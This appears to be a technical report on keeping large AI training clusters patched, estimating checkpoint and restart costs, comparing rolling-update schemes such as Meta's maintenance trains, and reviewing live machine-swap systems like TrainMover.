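An operator also can't rely on patching each server when it fails. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers a day, at most 0.7% of servers would fail within a three-day deadline and 3.2% within two weeks. Even after all 678 interruptions in Meta's 2026 job, at least 83% of the servers would still be unpatched. The share would be higher than that because some servers fail repeatedly.

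The spare machines that labs keep for failures don't solve this either. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. Patching that job by swapping in four updated machines at a time would take 256 rounds. Four spares are enough only because machines rarely fail together, whereas a faulty update could break every machine that receives it.

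## What does it cost to stop a run and restart it from a checkpoint?

A 16,384-GPU job loses about eight minutes of training in a planned stop and restart. That is roughly $6,000 at recent rental prices for NVIDIA H100 GPUs, if the machines are ready to continue at once. An unexpected failure costs more because the job must also repeat the work done since its last checkpoint.

### What a checkpoint holds and where it goes

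A checkpoint holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the optimizer state, the step number and the job's place in the training data. *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, assumes 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint of the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, is about 4.9 terabytes. *From Detection to Recovery* reports a similar measurement of about 1.3 terabytes for each checkpoint of a 102-billion-parameter model, or 13 bytes per parameter.

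The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to pause training, write everything to shared storage and continue. The length of the pause depends on how fast the storage can write. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 seconds for Llama 3, whose storage could write 2 terabytes a second. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* averaged 40 gigabytes a second while saving, and at that speed a Llama 3 checkpoint would take about two minutes.

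Buying faster storage might not have helped that cluster, which used only 16% of its storage system's maximum write speed. Most of its nodes tried to write at the same moment. The average write request took two seconds and spent 93% of that time in a queue.

Saving the checkpoint to memory first makes the pause much less dependent on storage. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes ByteDance's method. Each GPU copies its part of the checkpoint into the node's ordinary memory, which takes several seconds, then resumes training while a background process moves the copy to shared storage.

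A job can also keep copies of its checkpoint in the memory of other nodes, so that a replacement node can load what it needs from one of them. Epoch AI calculates that copying 4 gigabytes from each GPU to four others would take about a third of a second, and notes that Google used a similar method to train its Gemini models.

Checkpoint copies in memory protect a job against scattered hardware failures but not against a patch that needs a reboot, because rebooting a node erases its memory. If the operator reboots every node at once, no copy in memory survives, so the operator has to wait until a complete checkpoint has reached storage before starting the update.

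### How often should a job save?

A job that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, while one that saves too often wastes time on the pauses. Epoch AI expresses the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

where t is the time between saves, c is how long each save pauses training, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate of one GPU. The term c/t is the share of time spent saving, so a five-second pause every ten minutes costs 5/600, or 0.8%. The other term is the work lost to failures. The job fails gλ times an hour, and a failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, t/2.

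To find the best interval, differentiate L and set the result to zero:

dL/dt = −c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, which gives t = √(2c/(gλ))

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the total loss is √(2cgλ).

Epoch AI takes λ as one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, derived from the Llama 3 run. With 16,384 GPUs, gλ is 0.328 failures an hour, or one about every three hours. If a save pauses training for five seconds (0.00139 hours), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.00139 / 0.328) = 0.092 hours, or about 5.5 minutes. The job then loses 3% of its time, half of it to saving and half to repeated work. If a save takes a minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes and the loss is about 10%.

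The table adds the 2.5-second save that Epoch AI estimated for Llama 3 and a job with 100,000 GPUs.

| Pause for each save | 16,384 GPUs: best interval | 16,384 GPUs: time lost | 100,000 GPUs: best interval | 100,000 GPUs: time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 3.9 min | 2.1% | 1.6 min | 5.3% |
| 5 seconds | 5.5 min | 3.0% | 2.2 min | 7.5% |
| 1 minute | 19 min | 10% | 7.7 min | 26% |

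Because of the square root, a pause 12 times as long makes the loss about 3.5 times as large. The loss also scales with the square root of the failure rate. At the rate Meta reported in 2026, which was about 40% lower, the 3% loss would fall to about 2.3%.

The formula is approximate because it assumes at most one failure between saves. Epoch AI also gives an exact version, but at 16,384 GPUs, with each save taking one minute, it only raises the estimated loss from 10.5% to 10.6%. The formula also leaves out restart time, which matters more. Restart time adds the same loss whatever the interval, so it raises the total without changing the best choice of t. A 6.5-minute restart every three hours adds another 3.5%, which is more than the combined loss from saving and repeated work when each save takes five seconds.

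Operators can miss the best checkpoint interval without losing much more time. Doubling the interval given by the formula increases the lost time by only a quarter. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* saved every 2.2 hours for most of its run, although the formula gave an interval of 45 minutes. It lost an estimated 2.2% of its time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. When the team later shortened the interval to 81 minutes during another phase of training, the lost time came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

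### Why a planned stop repeats no work

The gλt/2 term disappears for a planned stop because the operator saves a checkpoint just before it, leaving only the time to save and the time to restart.

The benefit of planning a stop depends on how often the job saves. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, calculates that a 16,384-GPU job that saves every 30 minutes repeats 4,096 GPU-hours of work after an average failure, or 15 minutes on every GPU. With a save every 5.5 minutes, the figure falls to about 750 GPU-hours. So a lab whose checkpointing system saves often gains less from planning its stops, because it already loses little work in unplanned ones.

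Real stops show the same difference. *From Detection to Recovery* measured the work lost in 23 runs that ended abnormally and found an average of 0.98 hours, close to the half-interval that the formula predicts for saves every 2.2 hours. Runs that operators ended themselves shortly after a save lost three to six minutes of work, while some that failed unexpectedly lost two to three hours.

If the patch involves a reboot, the save before a planned stop takes slightly longer than a routine one. The operator can halt training while the background write finishes, or let training continue and discard the last few steps. Either way, the job loses about as much time as the write takes. The writes on the 504-GPU cluster took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, so a minute is a reasonable allowance for the whole save on a system with adequate storage.

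### What happens during a restart

The restart accounts for most of the lost time. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a large cloud provider's breakdown for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs, where an automated restart takes 6.47 minutes on average. The table compares this breakdown with Salpekar and colleagues' findings at Meta on about 100,000 GPUs.

| Stage | What happens | Average on 8,192 GPUs | On about 100,000 GPUs |
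|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | The old processes end and their connections close | 0.52 min | Not given |
| Rescheduling | The scheduler selects healthy nodes and prepares their software | 1.50 min | Up to 5 min; much less with spares waiting |
| Checkpoint loading | Each GPU receives its part of the saved state | 1.56 min | Little growth with size |
| Communication setup | The GPUs connect to one another in groups | 1.09 min | About 3.3 min |
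| Warm-up | The job reserves GPU memory, compiles code and starts loading data | 1.80 min | Several minutes for the first training step |
| **Total** | | **6.47 min** | **Up to 10 min** |

The 6.47 minutes don't include finding the fault, which a planned stop doesn't require. Meta's figures for individual stages are less certain because experiments at that size were too expensive to repeat. Meta reached the ten-minute total after a lot of engineering work to shorten restarts.

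Communication setup is the stage that grows most clearly with the size of the job. Meta's setup took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, twelve times as long for six times as many GPUs. At the larger size, setup took up a third of the restart time.

Software can affect setup time as much as the number of GPUs does, though. Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance found that the standard method took 1,047 seconds to connect 2,048 GPUs, partly because a central directory handled one request at a time. Replacing it with one that could handle many at once cut the time to 361 seconds. They then removed most of the points at which every GPU had to wait for all the others, which brought setup below 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and below 30 seconds on more than 10,000. The cloud provider in *TrainMover* needed 65 seconds for fewer GPUs than in that larger run, so its setup could probably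 have been faster.

Checkpoint loading can also become a bottleneck. When thousands of GPUs restart together, they all read from the same storage, and many need identical data. At ByteDance, one GPU in each group that needs the same data reads it and passes it to the rest over the fast network between GPUs.

Without such work, even a small cluster can restart slowly. The 504 GPUs in *From Detection to Recovery* took an average of 33 minutes to load their checkpoint and training data, five times as long as a complete restart on 16 times as many GPUs. Their storage was running at about a fifth of its maximum read speed, so the team concluded that a faster network would probably not help much. During early work on the same model, start-up once took more than eight hours because processes were competing for access to the data.

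A reboot can lengthen this stage further. Some restarts on that cluster were faster because nodes still held data in memory from the previous session, but rebooting for a kernel or firmware update clears that memory. A restart right after patching is therefore likely to be at the slow end of the cluster's usual range.

Restarts can also fail. Over 73 days, the cluster's software made 73 automatic attempts to restart stopped jobs, in 12 series, only four of which ended with a working job. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when people handled the recovery. Many of the automatic attempts followed hardware faults that were still present, so a planned restart on healthy nodes should succeed more often. But an update can introduce its own fault, and the restart is the first full-scale test of the new software.

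### The price of one planned restart

No average has been published for a restart on exactly 16,384 GPUs. Seven minutes is a reasonable assumption because it is slightly above the average for 8,192 GPUs and well below Meta's ten minutes for 100,000. Adding a minute to save the checkpoint means the job stops for eight minutes, which uses about 2,200 GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 8/60 hours).

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the stop costs between $6,000 and $7,700.

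Newer GPUs cost more to leave idle. Сизов (2026) reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that NVIDIA's B200 rented for $6.62 an hour by one index and $8.92 by another in early December 2026. The same eight minutes on 16,384 B200s would cost about $14,500 to $19,500, although each B200 does more work in that time than an older GPU.

GPU rental prices change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that one index of H100 rents rose 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. Much of the disagreement between published estimates also comes from the price they use. *Checkmate* estimates that the repeated work in the Llama 3 run cost up to $15 million, which implies about $8.70 per GPU-hour. At October's rental price, the same hours would cost $4.7 million. Even that is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that Meta saved a checkpoint only every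 30 minutes.

Renting 16,384 H100s for a week at $2.74 per GPU-hour costs about $7.5 million, and one planned restart a week would add less than 0.1% to that. A fix to the container needs only a restart of the job's processes, so the restart is close to its total cost. A lab therefore saves very little by putting off such a fix for weeks to protect its training time.

Fixes to lower layers cost more because they take nodes out of service. A complete H100 firmware installation can take two hours. If a lab stopped a whole job on 16,384 H100s for that long, it would lose about 33,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000, not counting power cycles and checks. A restart that went badly could cost nearly as much. At the same scale, the 1.9-hour median downtime from the 504-GPU cluster would cost about $85,000. For a lab planning a patch, the cost of a normal restart is therefore less of a concern than how long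 its nodes are down and whether the job restarts on the first attempt.

### Have newer systems made this cheaper?

Several recent systems save far more often than production jobs usually do. *Checkmate* is designed to save at every training step without slowing the job, by copying the gradients (the adjustments that GPUs exchange at each step) as they cross the network. *TierCheck* (2026) spreads checkpoints across fast and slow storage so that a job can usually recover from a fast copy. In its tests, *TierCheck* recovered completely from a software failure in less time than competing systems needed just to repeat lost work. The tests used models with 20 to 40 billion parameters, at most a tenth the size of the largest Llama 3 model, so they are weak evidence about frontier runs.

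These advances would help with failures much more than with patches. A planned stop already repeats no work, so checkpointing at every step would help little. Checkpoint copies in fast memory are lost when every node reboots. A lab that wants to lose less time to patching would gain more from faster communication setup and warm-up.

Production records from the past two years are mixed. Meta's 2026 job lost an average of five to eight minutes per stop, including repeated work. The Llama 3 run, on half as many GPUs, lost an average of at most 17 minutes per stop. Because that figure is an upper limit, the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but Meta at least kept the time lost per stop low while doubling the number of GPUs.

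Other runs still lose much more time to restarts. In late 2025, the 504-GPU cluster saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours and had 33-minute loading times. Reflection's Beam run lost as much as 70 minutes per recovery, if recoveries account for all the lost time.

On about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three by keeping most of the job running. Only the part of the job that contained the failed node restarts, and it loads its state directly from GPUs that are still running. This works for a patch only if the operator updates one part of the cluster at a time. If every node goes down together, the job has no running GPUs to load from and needs a full restart from storage.

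## How do operators test an update and roll it out while jobs keep running?

Operators usually test an update for several days on machines that run no production work, then install it on the rest of the fleet a small group at a time. In one detailed account from November 2026, testing takes about four days and the rollout takes two weeks. The total of about 18 days is too long for a flaw that must be fixed within 14, so a lab needs a faster process for urgent security fixes.

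### Testing before the rollout

*Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (2026), by release engineer Vinayak Vashishtha, describes a fleet of tens of thousands of machines with custom AI accelerators, which are chips designed for AI work. The owner is probably a large cloud provider, since Vashishtha uses cloud-computing terms such as regions, zones and instances, but it's unclear which one. The machines have much the same software layers as a GPU node, including accelerator firmware, management-controller firmware, network-card software and drivers. Each component has its own release schedule, and a typical fleet-wide release changes most of them at once.

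Vashishtha's team first runs every release for a few days on dedicated test machines, with communication stress tests, memory tests and long training benchmarks. The team also tries each update on a small part of the production fleet before the rest, as software companies often do. Health checks on those machines catch obvious failures, such as a machine that doesn't come back after a reboot. But the team doesn't rely on this step, because a single pilot rack can miss faults that appear only when hundreds of chips exchange data under full load, or after hours of continuous work.

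The team also tests whether it can undo the release. Undoing an update usually takes one click for ordinary software, but some updates to these machines make changes that the operator can't simply reverse, and an old version of one component may not work with a new version of another. The team therefore moves its test machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, and doesn't ship the release until both directions work cleanly.

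If the round trips run one after another, each must take less than five hours. An NVIDIA DGX H100 server could barely meet that limit, because a round trip needs two complete firmware installations, each taking close to two hours. Rolling back a security fix also restores the flaw, so an operator who might have to undo a patch needs a mitigation that works on the old version.

Tests of the whole system catch faults that tests of single components miss. In one of Vashishtha's examples, a firmware update lowered each accelerator's default power limit so that a full rack would stay within its power budget. The update passed every component test, but a standard training benchmark took 5% longer per step and failed its performance test. The firmware team had expected the slowdown and accepted it, but nobody had told the people responsible for the performance test. The company shipped the previous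 version instead and lost three days.

A slowdown like that would cost far more than the restart needed to install the update. On 16,384 H100s, a week's worth of training would take 5% longer, adding about $375,000 at the October 2026 rental price, while a planned restart costs about $6,000. An operator who checks only that the job restarts after a patch would miss the slowdown. Firmware packages can combine security fixes with other changes, so an operator may have to accept a slowdown to get a fix, at least until the vendor separates the two.

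In another fault, a management program stored an inventory of each accelerator card in a fixed amount of memory and never cleared that memory between cards. When a new version made each card's data about three times larger, the memory overflowed on the biggest machines. Tests on smaller machines could easily have missed this, so a test fleet needs at least one machine of every configuration in production.

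### A rollout that stopped itself

After testing, Vashishtha's team installs the release region by region over two weeks, starting with a small pilot zone and ending with the largest zones. No two zones in the same region update on the same day. The schedule also has to avoid holiday freezes and other releases still in progress.

Automatic health checks can stop the rollout at any point. Six days into one firmware rollout, the share of machines in one zone that rebooted uncleanly crossed a safety threshold, so the automation froze the rollout and alerted Vashishtha. A known hardware problem had left the machines stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the reboot only made the problem visible. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update, resumed the rollout and finished it nine days later.

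Six days plus nine is 15, so the false alarm seems to have delayed the two-week plan very little. It would have mattered more under a three-day deadline, where a few hours spent finding the cause would be a noticeable share of the time.

False alarms are likely on training clusters because nodes often fail for reasons unrelated to the update. At the rate in Meta's 2026 job, 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 3,000 nodes would have about 100 failures during a 15-day rollout even if the update caused none. The operator therefore has to compare the failure rate of updated nodes with their own rate before the update, or with the rate of nodes that haven't been updated yet.

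A small first group can also miss rare faults. If an update breaks one node in 20, a first group of 100 nodes has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one broken node. If the update breaks one node in 100, the chance falls to 63%. On a cluster of 3,000 nodes, the rarer fault would affect about 30, and in synchronous training one slow node delays all the others. A rare fault can therefore seriously damage a training job and still have a good chance of going undetected in the first group, which is why Vashishtha's team tests so much beforehand.

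### Meta's maintenance trains

Vashishtha describes individual releases moving through a fleet. The maintenance trains at Meta are instead a permanent rotation that picks up each new update:

1. Meta takes one maintenance domain, a small group of servers, out of production.
2. It installs every update that applies to those servers.
3. It verifies that they are stable and perform as they should.
4. It returns them to production and starts on the next domain.

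Only one domain is out of service at a time, so teams can count on the rest of the capacity at all times. Some of Meta's training jobs recur on a schedule or run continuously, and those teams couldn't plan if maintenance removed an unpredictable number of servers.

Meta doesn't publish the guaranteed time for a full cycle. After a security fix has been tested, the cycle's length normally determines how long servers wait for it. If the fix is ready halfway through a cycle, the next domain gets it at once, and the domain that has just finished gets it last, almost a full cycle later. A two-week cycle would leave the average server vulnerable for about a week after testing and the last one for about two. Updates that take a long time to install can have weaker guarantees and may be spread over several cycles, which would not suit an urgent fix.

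A scheduler called OpsPlanner coordinates this work and handles a million operations a day. It mainly prevents conflicts. For example, one team may want to reboot a server for a new kernel while another is replacing the firmware on the same server's network card, and a badly timed reboot could leave the card unusable. OpsPlanner puts overlapping operations in order, takes servers out of production and brings them back.

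OpsPlanner can also block a server from returning to production until it has the required updates. On a large cluster, some servers are always out for repair when their domain is updated. Without this check, they would rejoin with the old software after operators believed the whole fleet was updated.

The scheduler also controls two reserves of servers, one for planned maintenance and one for failures. If either runs out, the trains stop automatically, which keeps an update from using up the machines that jobs need to recover from ordinary hardware faults. However, a week with many hardware failures could delay a security fix unless the operator overrides the stop.

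Meta also protects against faulty updates by releasing changes in phases, so that only well-tested ones reach the whole fleet, and by automatically removing a failing update from the trains. The other updates can then continue, so a broken update doesn't hold up a security fix on the same train.

For problems that can't wait, Meta can run what it calls emergency trains, or carry out large-scale maintenance for updates that break compatibility. It doesn't say how fast an emergency train is. Meta could presumably speed one up by using larger domains, which would leave more servers idle, or by skipping non-urgent updates, which would make the maintenance less complete.

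### Why can nodes differ in some layers?

During a rotation, nodes with new firmware or drivers have to work on the same job as nodes with old ones. Meta accepts mixed versions in the lower layers, which are slow to change, but not in the job's container, which includes the CUDA library. In Meta's experience, hard incompatibilities between versions are rare outside CUDA.

Differences between nodes still make faults harder to find. If a job slows down while half of its nodes have new network firmware, engineers have to work out whether the cause is the firmware or something else the slow nodes have in common. Meta found consistency across a cluster highly important for debugging and avoiding incidents, so it keeps the period of mixed versions short. It also needed a lot of testing, special monitoring, and close cooperation with vendors to make mixed versions work.

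Installing all pending updates on each visit reduces the number of combinations to test. Suppose five updates come out during one cycle. If five teams installed them independently, in any order, a node could have any of 2^5, or 32, combinations of old and new versions. With a single train, a node has every update released before the train's last visit. That could be none of the five, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all five, which makes six combinations. Updates that take several cycles add some more.

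If a CUDA fix needs a newer GPU driver, every node in the job has to get the driver first, so a restart of a few minutes can become a wait for the train to finish its cycle. A lab can avoid some of these delays by keeping its drivers reasonably current, even when no security fix requires it.

### How many nodes should go at once?

Meta worked with its AI teams to choose the size of its domains, weighing the effect of interruptions against the capacity lost during maintenance. It reports that maintenance overhead fell significantly but doesn't publish the sizes it chose.

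A simple model shows how the choice works. Suppose one job uses a whole cluster except for a single domain, which is out for maintenance. When that domain is finished, the job restarts on it and leaves the next one. Let x be the domain's share of the cluster, T the length of a cycle and r the training time lost in each restart. The idle domain costs a share x of the capacity. A cycle has 1/x domains, with about one restart for each, so restarts take up r/(xT) of the time. The total loss is approximately

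L(x) = x + r/(xT)

This has the same form as the formula for the best interval between checkpoints. Setting its derivative to zero gives

1 − r/(x²T) = 0, so x = √(r/T)

For example, a cluster might have 2,000 nodes with eight GPUs each and a two-week cycle. A planned stop and restart at this size takes about eight minutes, and two weeks is 20,160 minutes, so the best domain size is √(8/20,160) ≈ 0.02, or 2% of the cluster (40 nodes).

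| Domain | Restarts per cycle | Time for each domain | Capacity idle | Time lost to restarts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nodes (1%) | 100 | 3.4 hours | 1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 40 nodes (2%) | 50 | 6.7 hours | 2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 nodes (5%) | 20 | 17 hours | 5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 200 nodes (10%) | 10 | 34 hours | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |

The time available for each domain matters as much as the total loss. All the nodes in a domain update in parallel, but the job can't move until the slowest one finishes. With 40 nodes per domain, the operator has 6.7 hours to install the update, restart the nodes and check them. With 20 nodes, the operator has 3.4 hours, which leaves little room for problems if a complete firmware update takes two hours.

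Larger domains work better when restarts are slow. If each restart delayed training by an hour instead of eight minutes, the best domain would be 5.5% of the cluster and the total loss would be 11%. So a lab that speeds up its restarts can also keep fewer nodes idle during maintenance.

Shorter cycles also favor larger domains. For a three-day cycle, the best size is 4.3%, or 86 nodes, which leaves only about three hours per domain. The loss during the rollout rises to 8.6%, but the rollout takes three days instead of 14. If the cluster holds a domain idle only for this update, the faster rollout loses the equivalent of 6.2 hours of training and the slower one loses 13.4. Time to notice faults is therefore a better reason than training time to spread a single urgent fix over two weeks.

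The model assumes a single job that fills the cluster. On a cluster with many small jobs, draining a domain interrupts only the jobs using it, so smaller domains make more sense. Where a rack works as one machine, though, a domain can't be smaller than a rack. On a cluster of GB200 racks with 16,000 GPUs, 2% of the cluster is four or five racks, and an operator updating the switches would have to take each one out of service as a whole.

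### Waiting for the next failure

Each restart in the table adds a stop to the training run. ByteDance avoids many such stops by holding non-urgent changes to its training code, such as new optimizations, until a failure stops the job anyway. It holds them for at most 24 hours.

The limit would rarely matter in a job that fails as often as the Llama 3 run did. If stops occur at random, 2.8 hours apart on average, the chance of a full day without one is e^(−24/2.8), or about one in 5,000. ByteDance's training run for a dense model on 9,600 GPUs had an incident only every 12 hours, so the chance there is about one in seven. In either case, a security fix to the container would take effect within a day of being ready, well within a three-day deadline.

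ByteDance changes the code without rebuilding the containers or moving the job to other machines. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues found that this made recovery up to 11 times as fast. It also makes faults easier to trace, because if the job moved to other machines and then failed, engineers wouldn't know whether the new code or the new machines had caused the failure. Waiting for a failure before changing the code loses some of this advantage, because the recovery may also replace a broken machine.

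If hardware tests find nothing wrong and a plain restart doesn't help, the system restores the earlier version of the code in case the new version caused the failure. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, this resolved 9.2% of failures, so new software regularly stops jobs even at a company that updates it constantly.

This method doesn't suit firmware updates, because every GPU in the job would have to wait while the firmware installs. Some firmware changes are also hard to reverse, unlike code changes.

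An operator could still use failures to avoid extra restarts during a firmware rollout. The nodes in one domain update while the job runs elsewhere, and the job could wait until its next failure to move onto them. In the 2,000-node example, failures at the rate in Meta's 2026 job would come every 5.2 hours on average. If each domain took three hours to update and then waited for a failure, the 50 domains would take about 17 days instead of 14. That delay is reasonable for routine maintenance but not for a fix with a two-week deadline.

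### Maintenance on rented and shared clusters

Cloud providers can often move an ordinary virtual machine to another server while it runs, a process called live migration. Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* states that virtual machines with GPUs or TPUs (Google's own AI chips) don't live migrate, so customers may have to actively manage the maintenance of these machines.

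Google Cloud lets customers maintain nodes in groups, with an option to do so in parallel. This suits synchronous training because maintaining all of a job's nodes together stops the job only once. Customers can also start an upgrade of Kubernetes, the software that manages their containers, during the same maintenance, which may avoid a second interruption.

The notice periods that help a lab plan its training can also delay a fix. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* list seven days' notice of unplanned maintenance as a feature for reserved capacity. That is more than twice as long as the shortest security deadline. Google Cloud must give at least this much notice, but customers can start scheduled maintenance themselves. Google Cloud says they can do this on reserved machines whether or not anything is running on them, so a lab could update its idle machines first and then move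 the job onto them.

CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, drains individual nodes for driver and hardware maintenance by letting their current work finish. This works for jobs that last hours, but not for a training run with weeks left.

CoreWeave warns that checkpoint reads and writes may pause during storage maintenance, and suggests halting jobs that save many checkpoints if possible. A lab that planned a security restart for the same hours could be unable to save or reload its job. Network updates can also overlap with a patch. In March 2025, CoreWeave set aside five hours at one site for firmware updates on several network devices, though it thought even a brief loss of internet access was unlikely.

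CoreWeave updates the firmware on new nodes and runs validation tests, cable checks and reliability assessments before the nodes join the production fleet. Replacing a node can therefore also bring in a firmware fix, if the provider's standard firmware already includes it.

A simpler method is to update the whole cluster in one maintenance window. Stanford's Marlowe cluster updated its firmware and worked on its network in a window of about eight hours. According to Stanford's *Planned Maintenance Window*, the job queue began to drain the day before, and staff planned to checkpoint running jobs where possible. Every node has the fix when the window ends, so no job has to run on mixed versions, but a faulty update can stop the whole cluster.

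The University of Geneva took the opposite approach to a GPU driver. According to its notice to users, *GPU Draining and Driver Update*, staff tested the driver on one node, then updated and rebooted each of the others as soon as it became free, without waiting for the rest to drain. Each node returned to service straight after its update. This causes little disruption when a cluster runs many independent jobs. Operators can't do it during a single large training job, because none of the job's nodes becomes free until the job stops.

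### When the update causes the outage

The main argument against patching quickly is that a faulty update can do the damage the operator feared from an attacker, or at least stop work for as long. Several outages in November 2026 made this argument more prominent. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to security patching, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Clayton said that some of the NSA's systems did "not come back up" as expected after the resulting patches.

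The outage took down an internal NSA network for classified communications. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites Clayton and multiple other sources for the link to PHP. The network went offline on 17 November and appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

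This is good evidence that patching can cause a long outage, but weaker evidence against patching fast. The PHP alert came in October, so the outage happened at least 17 days later, and the NSA said the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". It's also unclear whether the patch was defective. The restarts may have exposed existing faults, as in Vashishtha's frozen rollout.

A slow rollout doesn't guarantee safety either. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed worldwide on 11 November, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft traced part of the problem to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer. Weeks of use hadn't revealed the defect. Waiting helps only if the updated machines encounter the conditions that trigger the fault while someone is watching them.

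By a rough calculation, testing is still worthwhile. If an update stopped a job on 16,384 H100s for three days, the idle GPUs would cost about $3.2 million at the October rental price. The planned restart to install the update costs about $6,000. If just one update in 500 caused such an outage, the expected cost of outages would about equal that of the restarts.

Updating one domain first reduces this risk. If the first 40 nodes of a 2,000-node cluster failed for three days, the outage would cost about $63,000, and the job could continue on the other nodes. For an urgent fix, operators can also use that first domain for a short test by running a training benchmark on all 40 nodes. Those nodes have 320 GPUs, enough to reveal some faults that a pilot rack would miss, but not faults that appear only on thousands of GPUs or after many hours.

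A lab can save more time by dropping steps it doesn't need. Updating zones in the same region on different days helps a cloud provider, whose customers may rely on one zone while another is down, but it does little for a training job inside a single cluster. A fix released by itself also has fewer interactions to test than a release that changes most components together. A lab would have less reason to skip the training benchmark, since a restarted job can appear healthy while every step takes 5% longer.

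## Can machines be swapped out of a running job?

Machines can be swapped out of a running job, at least in tests. In the largest published test of a live swap, a 1,024-GPU job paused for less than 20 seconds while new machines took over from old ones. Meta removed a section of 8,192 GPUs from a job on about 98,000 GPUs and later returned it while the rest of the job continued. Google and Amazon already use related methods to recover from hardware failures. These methods shorten the pause in training, but each machine's update still takes as long to install.

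### Why does one new machine restart all the others?

The GPUs in a large job exchange data through communication groups, which are fixed sets of connected GPUs. NCCL, NVIDIA's standard software for this, can't normally change a group's members after creating it. To replace one machine, the operator usually has to destroy all the groups and build new ones, which involves every GPU in the job.

Lao and colleagues found that this setup took about 50 seconds on 64 GPUs, with each server belonging to seven groups. First contact between the machines took two seconds, mapping the network took nine, and opening connections within and between servers took the other 39.

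A new machine also has to warm up, and much of this happens only when the first real data arrives. In a test with a 10-billion-parameter model, warm-up took about 150 seconds on top of the communication setup. The first training step alone took 44 seconds, about six times as long as a normal one. If the model is split into stages on different machines, each stage needs output from the previous one, so the stages warm up one after another.

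Some research systems let a job drop a machine and continue, then add a replacement later. Adding the replacement is the slow part. In 32-GPU tests, it took more than 100 seconds with Oobleck and more than 200 with Parcae, while starting the whole job from scratch took about 100. A swap is therefore fast only if the new machine does most of its preparation before it joins.

### A planned swap, step by step

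TrainMover, the system that Lao and colleagues built at Alibaba, Harvard and the University of Texas at Austin, does this preparation in the background. For planned maintenance it works as follows:

1. At the start of the run, a few machines record the data they receive from other GPUs during the first training step or steps.
2. When maintenance is due, the system chooses a spare machine to replace the one that has to leave. Training continues.
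3. The spare loads a checkpoint and runs a practice training step alone. Whenever the step needs data from another machine, the spare uses the recording. This completes the warm-up without involving the rest of the job.
4. The remaining machines work out which connections will change and exchange the necessary details with the spare. The old connections stay in use.
5. At the end of a training step, the job pauses. The departing machine's neighbors connect to the new machine, which copies the latest weights and optimizer state directly from the departing one.
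6. Training resumes, and the operator can update the old machine.

Only step 5 stops the job. The copy contains the training state but not the operating system, so the new machine keeps its patched kernel and firmware. The copy also overwrites anything the practice step produced, so that step can't damage the model.

Each departing machine has its own replacement, so the departing machines can all copy their data at the same time. The copying time depends on how much data each GPU holds and hardly at all on the size of the job.

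### How long does the job pause?

On 1,024 GPUs, a planned swap with TrainMover paused training for less than 20 seconds, according to Lao and colleagues. A restart with Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, took nearly 300 seconds. The restart time excludes cleaning up the old job and scheduling the new one, so the difference in practice would be larger. After an unexpected failure, TrainMover took less than 30 seconds if a spare machine had already warmed up.

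In a test with a 5.12-trillion-parameter model, a restart took 221 seconds. Copying the state from the departing machine, instead of loading a checkpoint from storage, cut that to about 120 seconds. Preparing connections in advance saved another 44 seconds, and the practice step brought the pause down to 16 seconds.

Lao and colleagues also changed machines every ten minutes in a 1,024-GPU job. With TrainMover, the job spent 97% of its time making progress, compared with 42% when it restarted for each change. Patching rarely requires changes that often. A two-week rolling update with 50 maintenance domains changes machines every 6.7 hours, and at that interval even a 300-second restart takes up only 1.2% of training time.

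Patching requires moving many machines at once, and there is less evidence about how long that takes. When between 4% and 33% of a job's GPUs moved together, the pause was at most 6.15 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for a restart. But judging by the experiment's settings, the job had only 24 GPUs, so the largest move involved eight, the number in one ordinary server. Patching a 2,000-node cluster could mean moving 40 servers together. The copying runs in parallel, which is a good reason to expect a short pause at that scale too, but this is an extrapolation from a much smaller job.

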